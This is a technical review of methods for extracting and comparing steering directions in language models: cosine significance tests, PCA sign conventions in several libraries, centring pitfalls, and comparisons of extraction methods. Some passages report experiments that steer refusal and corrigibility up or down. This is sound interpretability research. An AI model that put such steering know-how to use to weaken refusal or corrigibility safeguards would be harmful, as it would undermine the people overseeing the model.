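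In *Trouble at Rest*, Saad, Gotts and colleagues (2012) used a simulated brain to trace the fault to how researchers estimate the common signal. The simulation had three unrelated regions and a background fluctuation that affected all of them. Removing the true background eliminated the correlations between regions, but removing the whole-brain average made the regions negatively correlated. The average contains some of each region's own signal, so subtracting it adds a small inverted copy of that signal to all the other regions. They recommend estimating nuisance signals from separate measurements, such as recordings of breathing and heart rate. In *The perils of global signal regression for group comparisons*, Gotts, Saad and colleagues (2013) found that subtracting the average also changed which pairs of regions were most strongly correlated and reversed the direction of differences between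 autistic participants and controls.

In another 2009 paper, Michael Fox and his colleagues confirmed the mathematics but defended the method. The two sides later wrote a joint review, *Towards a consensus regarding global signal regression* (2017). Murphy and Fox agree there that the arithmetic must produce some negative values in every scan, though they state the exact result for regression coefficients because correlations are only approximately centred on zero. But the arithmetic doesn't determine where in the brain those values fall, or whether they fall in the same places across people. Some studies had also found opposed networks without removing the global signal.

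Murphy and Fox add that the global signal contains real neural activity as well as noise, so whether to remove it depends on the question. They compare the choice to studying ripples on a pond on a windy day. An observer needs the motion shared by all the water to tell which way the wind is blowing, but would remove it to find where a pebble fell in.

The same reasoning applies to directions in a language model. A negative cosine after centring is weak evidence by itself, but if the cosine between refusal and hedging were far more negative than those of the other pairs in several models, centring alone would not explain it.

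### What size of cosine is surprising

The cosine between two random directions in d dimensions has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1/√d, which is 0.016 for 4,096 dimensions. On this basis, *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) treats any cosine beyond ±0.05 as more than three standard deviations from the mean. The cosine of −0.180 that Zhong and Li measured between a compliant persona and refusal in Llama would be more than 11 standard deviations below the mean.

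This test is very easy to pass because, by the shared-component formula, a component that makes up only 5% of each direction's squared length is enough to produce a cosine of −0.05. A slight difference in style or formatting could supply that component. Passing the test shows that two directions have something in common but doesn't identify it.

The test also assumes that a direction is equally likely to point anywhere. Real activations vary mostly along a small number of axes, and directions extracted from them tend to follow those axes. If all the variation were spread equally over ten axes, the standard deviation of the cosine between unrelated directions would be 1/√10, or about 0.32, and more than a fifth of pairs would have a cosine above 0.4 or below −0.4.

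*Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (2026) compared random directions drawn with the same covariance as real activations, meaning the same variances and correlations among the coordinates. The 95th percentile of the cosine between them was 0.26 in OLMo-3, 0.90 in a Llama model and 0.995 in a Qwen model. In the Llama and Qwen models, a few coordinates take enormous values, so nearly all the random directions point along them, and hardly any measured cosine could exceed that percentile. The paper corrects for this by dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation, leaving out the unusual tokens that produce the extreme values, and then recomputing both the directions and the random comparison.

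Shuffling the labels is usually a better test, because it keeps the real activations and the real extraction method and breaks only their link with the behaviour. *Supervised Semantic Differential for Cross-Cultural Concept Analysis* (2026) gives a recipe for two directions fitted to separate data. The analyst shuffles the labels in each dataset, refits both directions, records the cosine, and repeats this many times. The p-value is

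$$p=\frac{1+\text{number of shuffled cosines at least as extreme as the real one}}{1+\text{number of shuffles}}.$$

That paper tested for unusually high cosines, whereas someone who suspects opposition would count unusually low ones. If 4 of 999 shuffles gave a cosine of −0.4 or less, p would be 0.005. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026), which tests the effects of directions on a model's output, notes that the two kinds of comparison test different things. Random directions with matched covariance show whether any typical direction would have the same effect, and shuffled labels show whether the fitting procedure alone would produce it.

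A shuffle has to preserve anything that the analyst doesn't want to attribute to the behaviour. If two contrasts share a baseline, the analyst should shuffle examples among all three groups and then use the same shuffled baseline group in both contrasts. The shuffled cosines will cluster around +1/2, or −1/2 if one contrast is reversed, and the analyst has to compare the real cosine with that value.

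An ordinary shuffle breaks the link with length as well as the link with refusal, so a cosine that came entirely from length would look highly significant. To control for length, the analyst can shuffle only among replies of similar length. Abrahao did the equivalent for word frequency. Across 14 models, categories of more frequent words had shorter centred vectors, with an average correlation of −0.61. Shuffling words only within bands of similar frequency still gave −0.44, so frequency accounted for about 70% of the effect. The method fails if every refusal is shorter than every answer, because each band then contains only one class and shuffling changes nothing.

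*SteerCheck* (2026) warns about a variant for contrast pairs, which flips the sign of each pair's difference at random and then averages the results. The resulting directions may still be aligned with the real one. If every pair differs by nearly the same vector d, the average of the d's and −d's is still roughly a multiple of d. Its cosine with the hedging direction would repeatedly be near +0.4 or −0.4, so the real −0.4 would look ordinary. Adding more pairs doesn't help, because the remaining multiple of d and the random part shrink at the same rate. The analyst can at least measure how closely the shuffled directions align with the original.

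### When removing a component removes part of the behaviour

If length is the suspected cause, the analyst can project it out by replacing r with r − (r·u)u and h with h − (h·u)u. This gave the right answer in the opening example because u was known exactly and was perpendicular to both p and q. In practice, the analyst has to estimate u, and the estimate may include part of the behaviour's direction.

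If the analyst estimates the direction for "longer" from a mixed set in which most of the short replies are refusals, the estimate will lean away from refusal. Suppose this estimate is u − 0.5p, rescaled to length 1. Projecting it out of the two directions in the opening example changes their cosine from −0.39 to +0.34, when the correct value is 0. It also leaves the refusal direction with only 18% of its squared length, compared with 61% when the correct u is projected out. Saad and colleagues' advice applies here too, and the analyst would do better to estimate the length direction from ordinary answers that differ in length and contain no refusals.

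Estimating u from the directions being compared is even riskier. Kuli used SVD to find the main axis of the four emotion directions and projected it out. The cosine between angry and happy went from +0.69 to −0.56. Most of that change follows from the centring result. The angry, happy and surprised directions were all close to the shared axis, but the sad one was not. For three equally similar directions, projecting out their common axis is the same as subtracting their mean, which gives every pair a cosine of −0.5.

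Kuli then steered the model with the altered directions and scored the speech with an automatic classifier. With the original angry direction, the classifier gave an average probability of 0.184 that the speech was angry and 0.334 that it was happy. Removing half of the shared component raised angry to 0.288 and lowered happy to 0.162, but removing all of it lowered angry to 0.016. The shared component had made the two emotions harder to tell apart, but it also contributed much of the angry sound. Steering towards surprise got worse when any of the shared component was removed. These results come from one model, and no human listeners rated the speech.

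Researchers working with other models have met the same problem. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) removed a steering-vector component associated with carrying out the requested behaviour, and steering became consistently weaker. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) made all its personality-trait directions perpendicular to one another, but this harmed steering so much that it instead separated only the pairs with cosines above 0.5. The paper describes negative cosines between traits as "antagonistic", although its finding that traits share components leaves other explanations open.

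Removing length from the refusal direction could raise the same difficulty. Refusals may be short because there is little to say after declining a request, in which case brevity is part of refusing. An operator who wants to predict curt replies should leave length in. To test whether refusing is the opposite of being tentative, a researcher should remove length or, better, compare refusals and answers of the same length from the start.

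## How analysis software chooses a sign

A program that runs PCA has to return either v or −v, so the sign of the result always looks meaningful. Whether it is depends on how the program chose the sign after finding the axis. Some packages check the vector against labelled examples, while others apply a rule that ignores the labels. The analyst can find out which by reading the source code of the installed version.

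### A vote among labelled examples

One widely copied routine is `get_signs`. Shen (2024), in *Source code for panda_guard.role.defenses.repe_utils.rep_readers*, gives a version adapted from the code for the 2023 representation engineering paper whose PCA method vgel.me describes. The routine takes the training activations in groups. A group can be a contrast pair or a question with several possible answers, and the labels mark one item in each group as positive. For each component at each layer, the routine works as follows:

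1. It subtracts the training average from the activations and projects them onto the component. A comment in the code calls the subtraction moot, because it shifts every projection by the same amount and leaves their order unchanged.
2. It computes the fraction of groups in which the positive item has the highest projection, and the fraction in which the positive item has the lowest.
3. It returns +1 if "highest" is more common and −1 if "lowest" is.
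4. If the two fractions are equal, it returns +1.

Suppose there are five pairs, each made of a request the model should refuse and one it should answer. If the request it should refuse projects higher in one pair and lower in four, the fractions are 0.2 and 0.8, so the sign is −1. The component points towards answering, and multiplying it by −1 makes it point towards refusal.

When examples come in pairs, the routine chooses the sign by majority vote. In larger groups, many examples may not affect the sign, because the routine counts only how often the correct answer projects highest or lowest. If the correct answers to 100 four-option questions project highest 20 times, lowest 25 times and in between 55 times, the routine returns −1 because of a difference of five questions. It outputs only +1 or −1, so a user cannot tell this result from a unanimous one.

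The routine also returns the signs as a separate list instead of flipping the component itself. The function in Shen's file that scores new activations projects them onto the original, unflipped vector, so a falling score can mean more of the concept. Anyone who computes the cosine of two stored vectors has to multiply it by both stored signs, or its sign will still be arbitrary.

A lopsided vote shows which end of a direction the positive examples are on, but not that the direction stands for the concept. Shen's file includes a class that draws random directions and, by default, puts them through a similar vote. If every pair differs by nearly the same vector, almost any random direction will rank the pairs consistently, and the vote can be unanimous.

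### Comparing averages instead of counting

Xu, Mei and colleagues (2025), who wrote *EasySteer*, orient their PCA vectors by average projections instead. For a v of length 1, the gap between the positive and negative averages is the projection of the difference in means, and the program flips v if the gap is negative:

$$\text{mean}(v\cdot x^{+})-\text{mean}(v\cdot x^{-})=v\cdot(\bar x^{+}-\bar x^{-}).$$

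After this step, the vector never has a negative cosine with the difference in means from the same examples. The program flips the vector itself, so the user doesn't have to keep track of a separate sign.

Counting and averaging can give different signs. Suppose the positive example projects 1 unit higher than its partner in three pairs and 5 units lower in the fourth. `get_signs` counts three pairs against one and keeps the vector's sign. *EasySteer* computes an average gap of (1 + 1 + 1 − 5)/4 = −0.5 and flips it. Counting is less affected by a single outlier, while averaging keeps the vector consistent with the difference in means. But when the two rules disagree, the examples differ only weakly or inconsistently along v. Here, the analyst would do better to examine the fourth pair than to choose a rule.

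Even when a vector is oriented correctly, the meaning of its negative end can be unclear. Xu and colleagues allow the negative examples to be either opposite to the concept or merely independent of it, and the program orients the vector the same way in both cases.

### Rules that make no use of labels

Shen's file computes its components with the PCA function in scikit-learn, a general-purpose Python library. That function sets each component's sign by its own rule, before any check against labels. If the analyst's code has no such check, the components keep that sign.

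The library changed this rule in May 2024. The old rule used u, the vector that lists how far each example lies along the axis. Lightrun's *Add `u_based_decision` optionality to `sklearn.decomposition.PCA`*, a copy of a request from the library's issue tracker, explains that the program made the entry of u with the largest absolute value positive, so the most extreme example always got a positive score. According to the changelog, scikit-learn's *Version 1.5* (2024), PCA now sets the sign from the values in the component itself. The issue-tracker request describes an option that applies the old logic to the component, which would make the component's entry with the largest absolute value positive.

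According to the changelog, the reason is consistency between solvers, the numerical procedures that find the axes. Version 1.5 added a solver that works from the covariance matrix of the coordinates. It finds v without computing u, so a rule based on v is easier to apply to all solvers.

A refitted direction may therefore reverse after an upgrade, even on identical data. Suppose three centred activations are (−4, 3), (1.6, −1.2) and (2.4, −1.8). They lie on one line, so the component is (0.8, −0.6) or its negative. The older rule gives the most extreme example, (−4, 3), a positive score, so it returns (−0.8, 0.6). The newer rule makes the component's largest entry positive, so it returns (0.8, −0.6). If the old vector had a cosine of −0.4 with a hedging direction, the new one has a cosine of +0.4. A later check against labels would undo the change, but signs saved before the upgrade would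 be wrong for the new vectors.

It also follows that a single coordinate can now decide the sign of the whole vector. Suppose the two largest entries of a component, by absolute value, are 0.31 and −0.30. Slightly different examples change them to 0.30 and −0.31 and leave the other entries the same. The axis has hardly moved, but the largest entry is now negative, so the program reverses the vector. The cosine between the two results is about −0.9999.

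Some Llama and Qwen models have a few coordinates with enormous values, which may make the rule's choice of sign more stable but no more meaningful. Suppose the refusal and hedging components both have their largest entry, of size 0.7, in the same coordinate. The rule makes both entries positive, which adds 0.49 to the cosine. The remaining coordinates account for 0.51 of each vector's squared length, so they can subtract at most 0.51, and the cosine cannot fall below −0.02 however the behaviours are related. An analyst who saw only positive cosines in such a model might take them as evidence that all the behaviours are alike.

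llama.cpp, a program for running language models on ordinary computers, had no working rule at all when its developers recorded a June 2024 change titled *cvector*. A comment in the program's PCA code warns that "The output vector is randomly inverted". The code uses power iteration, which multiplies a trial vector again and again by a matrix built from the data until the vector settles on the main axis. A trial vector that leans towards v ends up at v, and one that leans towards −v ends up at −v, so a random starting point would produce a random sign. The developers listed a fix for inverted vectors among their edits and then its removal. They also added a difference-in-means option, which avoids the problem, but they left PCA as the default. In a later version packaged by Debian, the main file, llama.cpp's *cvector-generator.cpp*, subtracts the negative activations from the positive ones,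 calls the PCA code and saves the vectors it gets back, with no check against the labels in between.

Random signs do more damage when there is one vector per layer. An example in the llama.cpp instructions applies a vector at 22 layers, from 10 to 31. If each layer's sign were an independent coin flip, all 22 would agree only about once in two million runs. In every other run, some layers would push the model towards happiness while others pushed it towards sadness. Random signs can also spoil a chart of cosines by layer. If the cosine between the refusal and hedging directions jumps from −0.4 at one layer to +0.4 at the next, the jump may show a change in the model, but an analyst should rule out a flipped component first.

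### How centring can delete the contrast

Centring a set of activations for PCA preserves the gap between positive and negative examples, because that gap is part of the variation. But many programs run PCA on the differences within pairs. The average of those differences is the difference in means, so centring subtracts the contrast that the analyst wanted to find.

In this example, four contrast pairs have differences (positive minus negative) of (3, 3), (3, −3), (3, 1) and (3, −1). The first coordinate measures the behaviour and is 3 higher for the positive example in every pair. The second coordinate varies for unrelated reasons. The mean difference is (3, 0).

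| Pair difference | After centring | Projection of the difference on (0, 1) | Example that projects higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | (0, 3) | 3 | Positive |
| (3, −3) | (0, −3) | −3 | Negative |
| (3, 1) | (0, 1) | 1 | Positive |
| (3, −1) | (0, −1) | −1 | Negative |

All the remaining variation is in the second coordinate, so PCA returns (0, 1) or (0, −1). Both are at right angles to the difference in means, because the behaviour was perfectly consistent and so contributed no variance.

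No orientation step can fix this. The positive example has the higher projection in half of the pairs and the lower in the other half, so `get_signs` returns its default of +1. The averages are equal, so *EasySteer*'s rule doesn't flip anything. Both rules therefore keep whatever sign the PCA function returned. If the hedging direction is (−0.4, 0.92), its cosine with the difference in means is −0.4, but its cosine with the PCA vector is 0.92 or −0.92, depending on that vector's sign. The analyst would report strong similarity or strong opposition, neither of which would have anything to do with refusal.

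Real examples rarely produce an exact tie. With a hundred pairs, the vote might be 52 to 48, which gives the vector a definite sign and hides that it barely separates the examples. This may contribute to a result in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025), where difference in means outperformed PCA on most tasks and PCA seemed to perform poorly when the examples varied nearly at right angles to the steering vector.

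### Keeping the contrast by changing the order of subtraction

A program can protect the contrast by subtracting in a different order for different pairs. Suppose every pair differs by the same vector μ plus unrelated variation, and a fraction q of the pairs have the positive example first. The average difference is then (2q − 1)μ, and the variance left along μ after centring is

$$\|\mu\|^2-(2q-1)^2\|\mu\|^2=4q(1-q)\|\mu\|^2.$$

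None of the contrast survives if every pair is in the same order (q = 1), 36% survives at q = 0.9, and all of it survives if half the pairs are in each order. With many pairs like the four in the table, the contrast starts with a mean square of 9 along the first coordinate, compared with 5 along the second, so PCA will find the behaviour as long as no more than about 83% of the pairs are in the same order.

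Random shuffling usually produces a mix of both orders in a large set of pairs, but it is less reliable with a small one. If a program flips a coin to decide whether to reverse each of four pairs, it will reverse all of them or none of them one time in eight.

The PCA class in Shen's file mean-centres its input, so the result depends on how the calling code prepared the pairs. `get_signs` works whether the order within pairs is fixed or varies, because it looks up the positive item's position in each group's labels. A user who copies the class but gives it differences taken in a fixed order could lose the contrast without any error message.

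Pooling each difference with its own negative is more reliable than shuffling because it makes the average exactly zero. The steering-vectors library does this, according to the comments in a script called *train with library*. In the example, the four differences become eight vectors with a variance of 9 along the first coordinate and 5 along the second, and PCA returns (1, 0) or (−1, 0). The *EasySteer* variant that subtracts each pair's midpoint has the same effect. *EasySteer*'s other variant applies PCA directly to the differences in a fixed order, so a PCA function that centres its input would remove their mean.

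Pooling recovers the axis but not its sign, so the program must still use the labels to choose the sign. Here the choice is clearly (1, 0), because the positive example projects higher on it in all four pairs.

### Two bug reports about *repeng*

The steering-vector library *repeng* (Vogel, 2024) uses some code from the representation engineering repository, according to its instructions. It runs PCA on differences taken in a fixed order, so the average contrast should disappear here too, yet the examples on vgel.me mostly behave as intended. Adding the honesty vector makes the model tell its boss the truth about being late for work, and subtracting it makes the model claim that the sky was green.

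The likely explanation is that the strength of the contrast varies between pairs. Suppose the four differences are (1, 1), (5, 1), (1, −1) and (5, −1). Their mean is again (3, 0), but after centring they are (−2, 1), (2, 1), (−2, −1) and (2, −1). The variance is 4 along the first coordinate and 1 along the second, so PCA finds the right axis. The post builds its honesty pairs by cutting off about 300 factual sentences at many different points, and an instruction to lie may well affect the activations more at some of those points than at others. Centred PCA can therefore work, but only if the strength of the contrast varies more than anything else does.

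bamdad, in *Two bugs in repeng*, reports a case where it fails completely. The user wants a vector for a single concept, so the positive prompt is always "Tell me about oceans." and only the negative prompt changes, running through a list of baseline words. Let p be the activation for the constant prompt, nᵢ the activation for each baseline prompt, and n̄ their average. Each difference is p − nᵢ, and centring gives

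$$(p-n_i)-(p-\bar n)=\bar n-n_i.$$

The constant prompt about oceans cancels out, so one about mountains would give the same vector. PCA then finds the axis along which the baseline words differ most. When bamdad ran PCA on the negative activations alone, the absolute cosine with *repeng*'s vector was 1.000 at every layer.

The vector was also unstable. bamdad split the examples in half and extracted a vector from each half. The two vectors had a similarity of roughly 0.1 to 0.4 with *repeng*'s method and about 0.98 with difference in means on the same data. bamdad criticizes the method only for constant positive prompts and makes no claim about *repeng*'s normal use, where both prompts vary. The four-difference example suggests that normal use can also fail, because a contrast of constant strength disappears even when both prompts vary.

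Labels would still give such a vector a sign. If the oceans activation happened to fall above most of the baseline words on the axis along which those words vary, a vote would turn the vector towards "oceans". The same could happen with a refusal direction built from one fixed refusal and many different answers. Its cosine with the hedging direction would then describe how the answers differ from each other, so a negative value would not be evidence about refusing.

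The other bug made *repeng* return a different vector each time it ran on the same input. The library lets scikit-learn choose the solver. According to documentation reproduced by Pyleoclim, a climate data package that uses the same function, the automatic setting picks a randomised solver for large tables when the user wants only a few components. Language-model activations have thousands of coordinates, so they normally qualify. A randomised solver starts from random numbers and refines an approximate answer, and *repeng* did not set a seed, the starting value that would make those numbers the same every time.

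The starting point hardly matters for strong concepts, because one axis stands out and nearly every starting point leads to it. For weak or abstract concepts, bamdad found cosines between runs of only 0.52 to 0.90 (angles of about 59 to 26 degrees). The axis itself had moved, as tends to happen when several axes have nearly equal variance. A sign flip alone would have given a cosine near −1.

An axis that moves between runs can still change the sign of a comparison. Suppose one run gives a refusal direction with a cosine of −0.4 to a fixed hedging direction, an angle of about 114 degrees. If a second run's refusal direction is 59 degrees from the first, it could be anywhere from 55 to 172 degrees from the hedging direction, with a cosine between about +0.57 and −0.99. Even if the two runs' directions have a cosine of 0.90 with each other, the second run's cosine with hedging could be as high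 as +0.04. The negative sign is therefore not reliable until the analyst has repeated the extraction.

bamdad submitted a one-line fix that switches to the exact solver. Setting a seed would also make the runs identical, but it would only repeat one approximate answer, and the analyst would no longer see how much the answer depended on chance. The exact solver removes the chance element for a given set of examples. It can't stop the axis from moving when the examples change.

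A simple test detects both a wrong sign and a lost contrast in any of these packages. The analyst computes the difference in means from the same labelled examples and takes its cosine with the vector the package returned. If the cosine is clearly negative, the vector points towards the negative examples and needs flipping. If it is near zero, the vector captures little of the average contrast, as in the four-difference example, and flipping it won't help.

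## Controlled comparisons of extraction methods

Checking a vector against the difference in means is useful only if the difference in means is a good direction. Several studies have tested this by applying different extraction methods to the same examples and using the resulting vectors to steer a model or detect a concept.

### An evaluation that favours difference in means

In *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, Im and Li begin with an idealised case, in which every positive activation equals its negative partner plus the same vector v*:

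$$h_i^{+}=h_i^{-}+v^{*}.$$

Averaging the differences gives v* exactly, including its sign and length. PCA of the centred differences can't identify a direction, because identical differences have no variance. If a linear probe starts from zero weights, the first training step moves the weights along v*, but later steps can move them away from that direction.

Im and Li also prove that, for any set of contrast pairs, the difference in means is the vector v that minimises the average squared distance between h⁻ + v and h⁺. This follows because an average minimises squared error. But the vector that minimises this distance between activations need not be the one that changes the model's answers most.

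Im and Li tested Llama-7B-Chat on seven behaviours, including refusal and corrigibility (willingness to accept correction). Each question had two lettered answers, one showing the target behaviour. They took every vector from layer 13, added or subtracted it with a multiplier between 0.5 and 3, and used separate questions to choose the best multiplier for each sign. The table gives the average probability, in percent, of the target letter for three behaviours, first with the vector added and then subtracted.

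| Behaviour | Difference in means | PCA of differences | PCA of activations | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 87.5 / 23.3 | 64.5 / 63.0 | 64.9 / 63.7 | 79.2 / 48.7 |
| Corrigibility | 85.7 / 24.3 | 64.3 / 51.5 | 63.9 / 63.1 | 79.5 / 37.1 |
| Self-awareness | 64.9 / 14.4 | 36.2 / 32.6 | 35.9 / 32.9 | 40.3 / 17.6 |

Difference in means did best on all seven behaviours, whether Im and Li added or subtracted the vector. The PCA vectors for refusal had almost no effect. Wrong signs are unlikely to explain this, because a reversed vector would make the target letter less likely when added than when subtracted, and both kinds of PCA vector did the opposite on all seven behaviours.

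PCA may have returned the contrast between the answer letters instead of the behaviour. Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024), in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, describe the same kind of dataset, with the letters randomised so that the behaviour is sometimes answer A and sometimes answer B. Each difference then contains the behaviour plus or minus the contrast between the two letters. If the behaviour contributes 1 and the letters contribute 3, the differences are (1, 3) and (1, −3) in roughly equal numbers. Averaging cancels the letters and leaves (1, 0), whereas PCA returns the letter axis, (0, 1), with or without centring.

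The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of a vector's direction from the effect of its length. Im and Li scaled the PCA vectors to length 1, left the difference in means at its natural length, and used the same range of multipliers for both. A PCA vector could therefore move an activation by at most 3 units. If the difference in means was much longer than 1, the same multipliers moved activations farther.

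Difference in means did less well when the model wrote free text. GPT-4 rated how strongly each answer showed the behaviour, and the score was the rating with the vector added minus the rating with it subtracted. Difference in means did best on four behaviours and the probe on the other three. PCA of differences scored below zero on three of the seven behaviours. Those vectors may be reversed, but the scores may also be noise, since the lowest was −0.46 on a ten-point scale.

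Difference in means ranked first on refusal with a score of 0.4, the gap between a rating of 10 when Im and Li added the vector and 9.6 when they subtracted it. The PCA vectors gave ratings between 4.3 and 4.6 either way. There is no rating for the unsteered model, but if the model would also have rated near 4.5 without steering, subtracting the difference-in-means vector made it refuse more, which the score does not show.

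Even a correctly oriented vector can move many examples the wrong way. On multiple-choice questions where the unsteered model already preferred the refusing answer, adding the difference-in-means vector lowered that answer's probability by about 34 percentage points on average. The average across all questions still rose because of large gains on the other questions.

### A study in which PCA came out ahead

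*Where Steering Signals Come From* (Ye, Ran and colleagues) reports nearly the opposite ranking. It describes PCA of centred differences as the strongest method in its main comparison, although that method fails in the idealised case.

One study mainly tested which text and which tokens the activations should come from. It steered Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B towards 20 targets: 11 everyday subjects such as coffee, seven styles or moods, refusal, and nonsense. Each vector came from 16 source prompts. A steered answer counted as a success only if an automatic judge found that it showed the target and was still readable.

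On Gemma, PCA of differences and difference in means performed more similarly than the overall verdict suggests. Across six choices of text and tokens, PCA of differences did better three times, worse twice and the same once. Its average success rate was 0.65, and that of difference in means was 0.61. Nearly all of this gap came from one condition, in which activations were averaged over the tokens of answers without their prompts. When that condition is excluded, both methods average 0.67.

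For refusal, the ranking depended on which tokens the vectors came from. PCA succeeded more often with the last token of the prompt (0.64 against 0.54), but difference in means did better with the last token of the answer (0.63 against 0.40).

PCA had a clearer lead when Ye and colleagues used prompts that stopped just before the target behaviour. They then subtracted a matched prompt instead of ordinary negative examples. The matched prompt had the same final question and opening words of the answer, but not the instruction or examples that called for the behaviour. They call this tail subtraction. The table gives average success rates.

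| Model | Ordinary negatives: means | Ordinary negatives: PCA | Tail subtraction: means | Tail subtraction: PCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.601 | 0.769 | 0.863 | 0.862 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.348 | 0.475 | 0.546 | 0.590 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.584 | 0.650 | 0.725 | 0.770 |

With better-matched pairs, PCA's lead disappeared in Gemma and shrank in the other two models. Changing the baseline mattered more than changing the method. In every model, difference in means with tail subtraction beat PCA with ordinary negatives.

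Several differences in design could explain why the two studies disagree. Ye and colleagues used no answer letters that PCA could pick up, and their prompts may have varied in how strongly they evoked the target. If so, part of the contrast would survive centring. They also chose a separate range of strengths for each method, so PCA was not limited to weak steering.

The search procedure matters most for the sign. Im and Li fixed the layer, so a reversed PCA vector could not be replaced by one from another layer. Ye and colleagues tried four source depths, four depths for adding the vector and several strengths, and kept the best score. If PCA returned a random sign at each source depth, all four vectors would be reversed only one time in 16. The search would usually find a correctly oriented vector, and the reported score would not show whether any others were reversed. If the strengths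 included negative values, the search could correct any reversed vector. Neither study gives a rule for orienting its PCA vectors.

### Directions that detect a concept and directions that change it

A linear probe can classify examples very well and still be a poor vector for steering. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, measured how far the two uses diverge by testing a whole range of directions computed from the same examples. Let Δμ be the difference in means and Σ the within-class covariance, which describes how widely the activations spread around their own class average. Each value of λ gives a direction

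$$w_\lambda\;\propto\;(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}\Delta\mu.$$

When λ is very large, Σ hardly matters and the direction is the difference in means. When λ is small, the formula gives less weight to directions in which members of the same class differ widely, which makes the two classes easier to tell apart. Sadeghi and Becker measure λ in units of τ, the average within-class variance per coordinate.

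Every direction in this family has a positive cosine with the difference in means, because (Σ + λI)⁻¹ is positive definite. The labels therefore give all of these directions a consistent sign. But two of them can still have cosines of opposite sign with some other direction.

For example, suppose the difference in means for refusal is (3, 1) and the within-class variances are 9 and 1. As λ approaches zero, the direction approaches (3/9, 1/1), or about (0.33, 1). A hedging direction of (1, −2) has a cosine of +0.14 with the difference in means and −0.71 with the small-λ direction. Only the small-λ direction makes refusal look like "anti-hedging", although both refusal directions come from the same examples and have the right orientation.

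Sadeghi and Becker tested truthfulness and sentiment in LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. To compare steering fairly, they adjusted the strength of each direction so that they all changed the model's predictions on neutral sentences by the same amount. They measured detection as the chance that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one.

Detection was best near λ = τ, at 0.96 to 0.98, and fell to between 0.60 and 0.89 at the difference in means. Steering was strongest with λ between 10τ and 316τ, closer to the difference in means. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best steering direction was closer to the difference in means than the best detection direction was. At the small-λ end, the cosine with the difference in means was only 0.25 to 0.46, an angle of 63 to 76 degrees.

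For truthfulness, the direction at λ = τ steered only 21% to 64% as strongly as the difference in means. For sentiment, the best detector initially steered about as well as the difference in means. But when Sadeghi and Becker extracted the directions from the same short texts they used for steering, the direction at λ = τ steered only 22% to 54% as strongly as the difference in means. They conclude that researchers should test a probe direction before reusing it for steering. The same caution applies to cosines, because the angle between two probes may differ greatly from the angle between the corresponding differences in means.

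In a second experiment, Sadeghi and Becker found that two directions can have a negative cosine and still push the model the same way. They fitted linear maps between the models on neutral text and used these to map each model's difference in means into the others. The sentiment directions mapped into Gemma from LLaMA and Qwen had cosines of −0.17 and −0.02 with Gemma's own direction, but still steered sentiment the right way, with 72% and 70% of its effect.

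To study abstention, Sadeghi and Becker extracted a direction for "unknown" by contrasting questions the model never answered correctly with those it answered correctly at least once. Qwen's direction had a cosine of −0.36 with Gemma's, but adding it to Gemma still raised abstention by 7 percentage points on questions where Gemma had been giving uncertain wrong answers. Gemma's own direction raised it by 18 points and a random direction by 1.

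Sadeghi and Becker suggest that, for sentiment, most of the length of Gemma's difference in means lies along directions that do not carry the concept, and they think the same holds for "unknown". Two vectors could then have a negative cosine and still affect behaviour in the same way. For example, if only the first coordinate affects behaviour, (1, 3) and (1, −1) both raise that coordinate, although their cosine is −0.45. Sadeghi and Becker did not steer with the carried vectors reversed, which would have tested their signs more directly.

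### Sparse autoencoders applied to steering vectors

Researchers also interpret steering vectors by passing them through a sparse autoencoder and reading the list of active features. In 2024, Mayne and colleagues showed that this procedure gives misleading lists. If the list for a refusal vector included a feature for confident language and none for hedging, it would therefore not be reliable evidence for the "anti-hedging" reading.

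They used the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 2B and an existing autoencoder with 16,384 features at layer 14. Their main vector was a difference in means for corrigibility, from a dataset of 340 contrast pairs. The encoder computes feature weights from an input x as

$$f(x)=\sigma(Wx+b),$$

where W is a matrix, b is a fixed vector called the bias, and σ replaces values below a threshold with zero.

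The first problem is that the autoencoder was trained on ordinary activations, which are much longer than steering vectors. When the input x is short, Wx is small and the bias largely determines the output. To show this, Mayne and colleagues passed in a vector of zeros. The five most active features for the zero vector included four of the top five for the corrigibility vector, with similar weights. The top feature, number 4888, had a weight of 89.06 for the zero vector and 95.04 for corrigibility. The same two features ranked highest for corrigibility and six other behaviours, including refusal.

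Making the steering vector longer doesn't solve this. Ordinary activations have a large negative component along feature 4888 whatever the text, and the encoder's bias compensates for it. Subtracting the activations for negative examples from those for positive ones cancels that component, and scaling the difference cannot restore it.

The second problem concerns the sign. Suppose the autoencoder's account of activations is correct, so that a positive example is a sum of dictionary vectors dᵢ with non-negative weights aᵢ, and a negative example is a sum with non-negative weights bᵢ. Their difference is

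$$h^{+}-h^{-}=\sum_i(a_i-b_i)\,d_i.$$

The weight aᵢ − bᵢ is negative whenever a feature is more active on the negative example. The encoder cannot return a negative weight, so it returns zero. If a hedging feature had a weight of 1 on refusals and 4 on answers, its correct weight in the refusal vector would be −3, but the feature list would show 0.

Many features are more active on negative prompts than on positive ones. For corrigibility, they made up 51.2% of the features active on either set of prompts. Mayne and colleagues also ranked features by the average difference in weight between positive and negative prompts. Across the seven behaviours, between 44 and 58 of the top 100 features had negative differences (47 for refusal). A reader of the ordinary feature list would miss nearly half of what distinguishes the two sets of prompts.

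The encoder can also turn a negative weight on one feature into a positive weight on another. Feature 14004 was strongly active on the negative corrigibility prompts but not on the positive ones, so the steering vector pointed away from it. Its cosine with feature 3517 was −0.82, so a vector that points away from 14004 tends to point towards 3517. A component of −10 along feature 14004 contributes +8.2 along feature 3517. The encoder's output included feature 3517 as active in the steering vector, although it was rarely active on either set of prompts. This is better explained by corrigibility involving less of feature 14004, but someone reading the list of active features would conclude that it involves feature 3517.

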